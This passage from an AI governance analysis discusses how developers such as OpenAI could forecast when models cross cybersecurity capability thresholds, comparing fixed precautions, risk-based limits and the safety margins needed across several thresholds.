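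The EU rule concerns models above the highest tier a developer has already reached. OpenAI's scale for cyberattacks has three tiers, and the description of the third is almost identical to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra met. If the two are equivalent, OpenAI has no tier left to forecast in cybersecurity, although models will keep getting better at hacking.

The remedy is to define another level before a model reaches the current top one. METR's template always includes at least one level beyond a developer's current models. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy planned two levels ahead, but GovAI reports that the company now describes safeguards only for the next level because it found more distant plans "overly rigid". A compromise may be to define distant levels early and add their safeguards as models approach them, since a forecast needs only the definition. Until OpenAI adds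 a level, it can still forecast how often Astra will succeed at specific attacks as more people use the model.

**Fixed precautions.** Some would skip the forecast and assume the worst about every new model. OpenAI did something like this in December 2025. Its models' best score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, which multiplied the odds of success by more than eight. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company then began planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability.

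With scores rising that fast, the cost-and-loss rule would probably have given the same advice. Fixed precaution works well near a threshold and for cheap safeguards. It gives less guidance on which expensive safeguards to begin first for thresholds several generations away. The EU code includes forecasting in its statement of the precautionary principle, which concludes that developers should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

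**Risk thresholds.** The case for replacing capability thresholds with limits on the chance of harm is stronger, because harm is what the public cares about. METR's template mentions one possible limit, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating a limit lets outsiders judge it and notice if a developer later relaxes it.

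A developer still needs a forecast to know whether it is within such a limit. Suppose it will accept a 1% chance of serious harm from its next model, and thinks a crossing without safeguards would cause that harm one time in five. It can then accept a 5% chance of such a crossing, which gives the 8.8-point margin at the slower rate. If such a crossing is twice as likely to cause the harm, the acceptable chance falls to 2.5% and the margin grows by 1 point, to 9.8. Switching from the slower rate to the faster one changes the margin more, by 3.3 points.

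The limit also has to cover all the thresholds together. OpenAI's framework tracks four kinds of systemic risk. If a developer were exactly at its 95% margin for one threshold of each kind, and the four were independent, its next model would have a 19% chance of crossing at least one. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer would need a margin of 10.6 points for each threshold at the slower rate and 13.9 points at the faster one.
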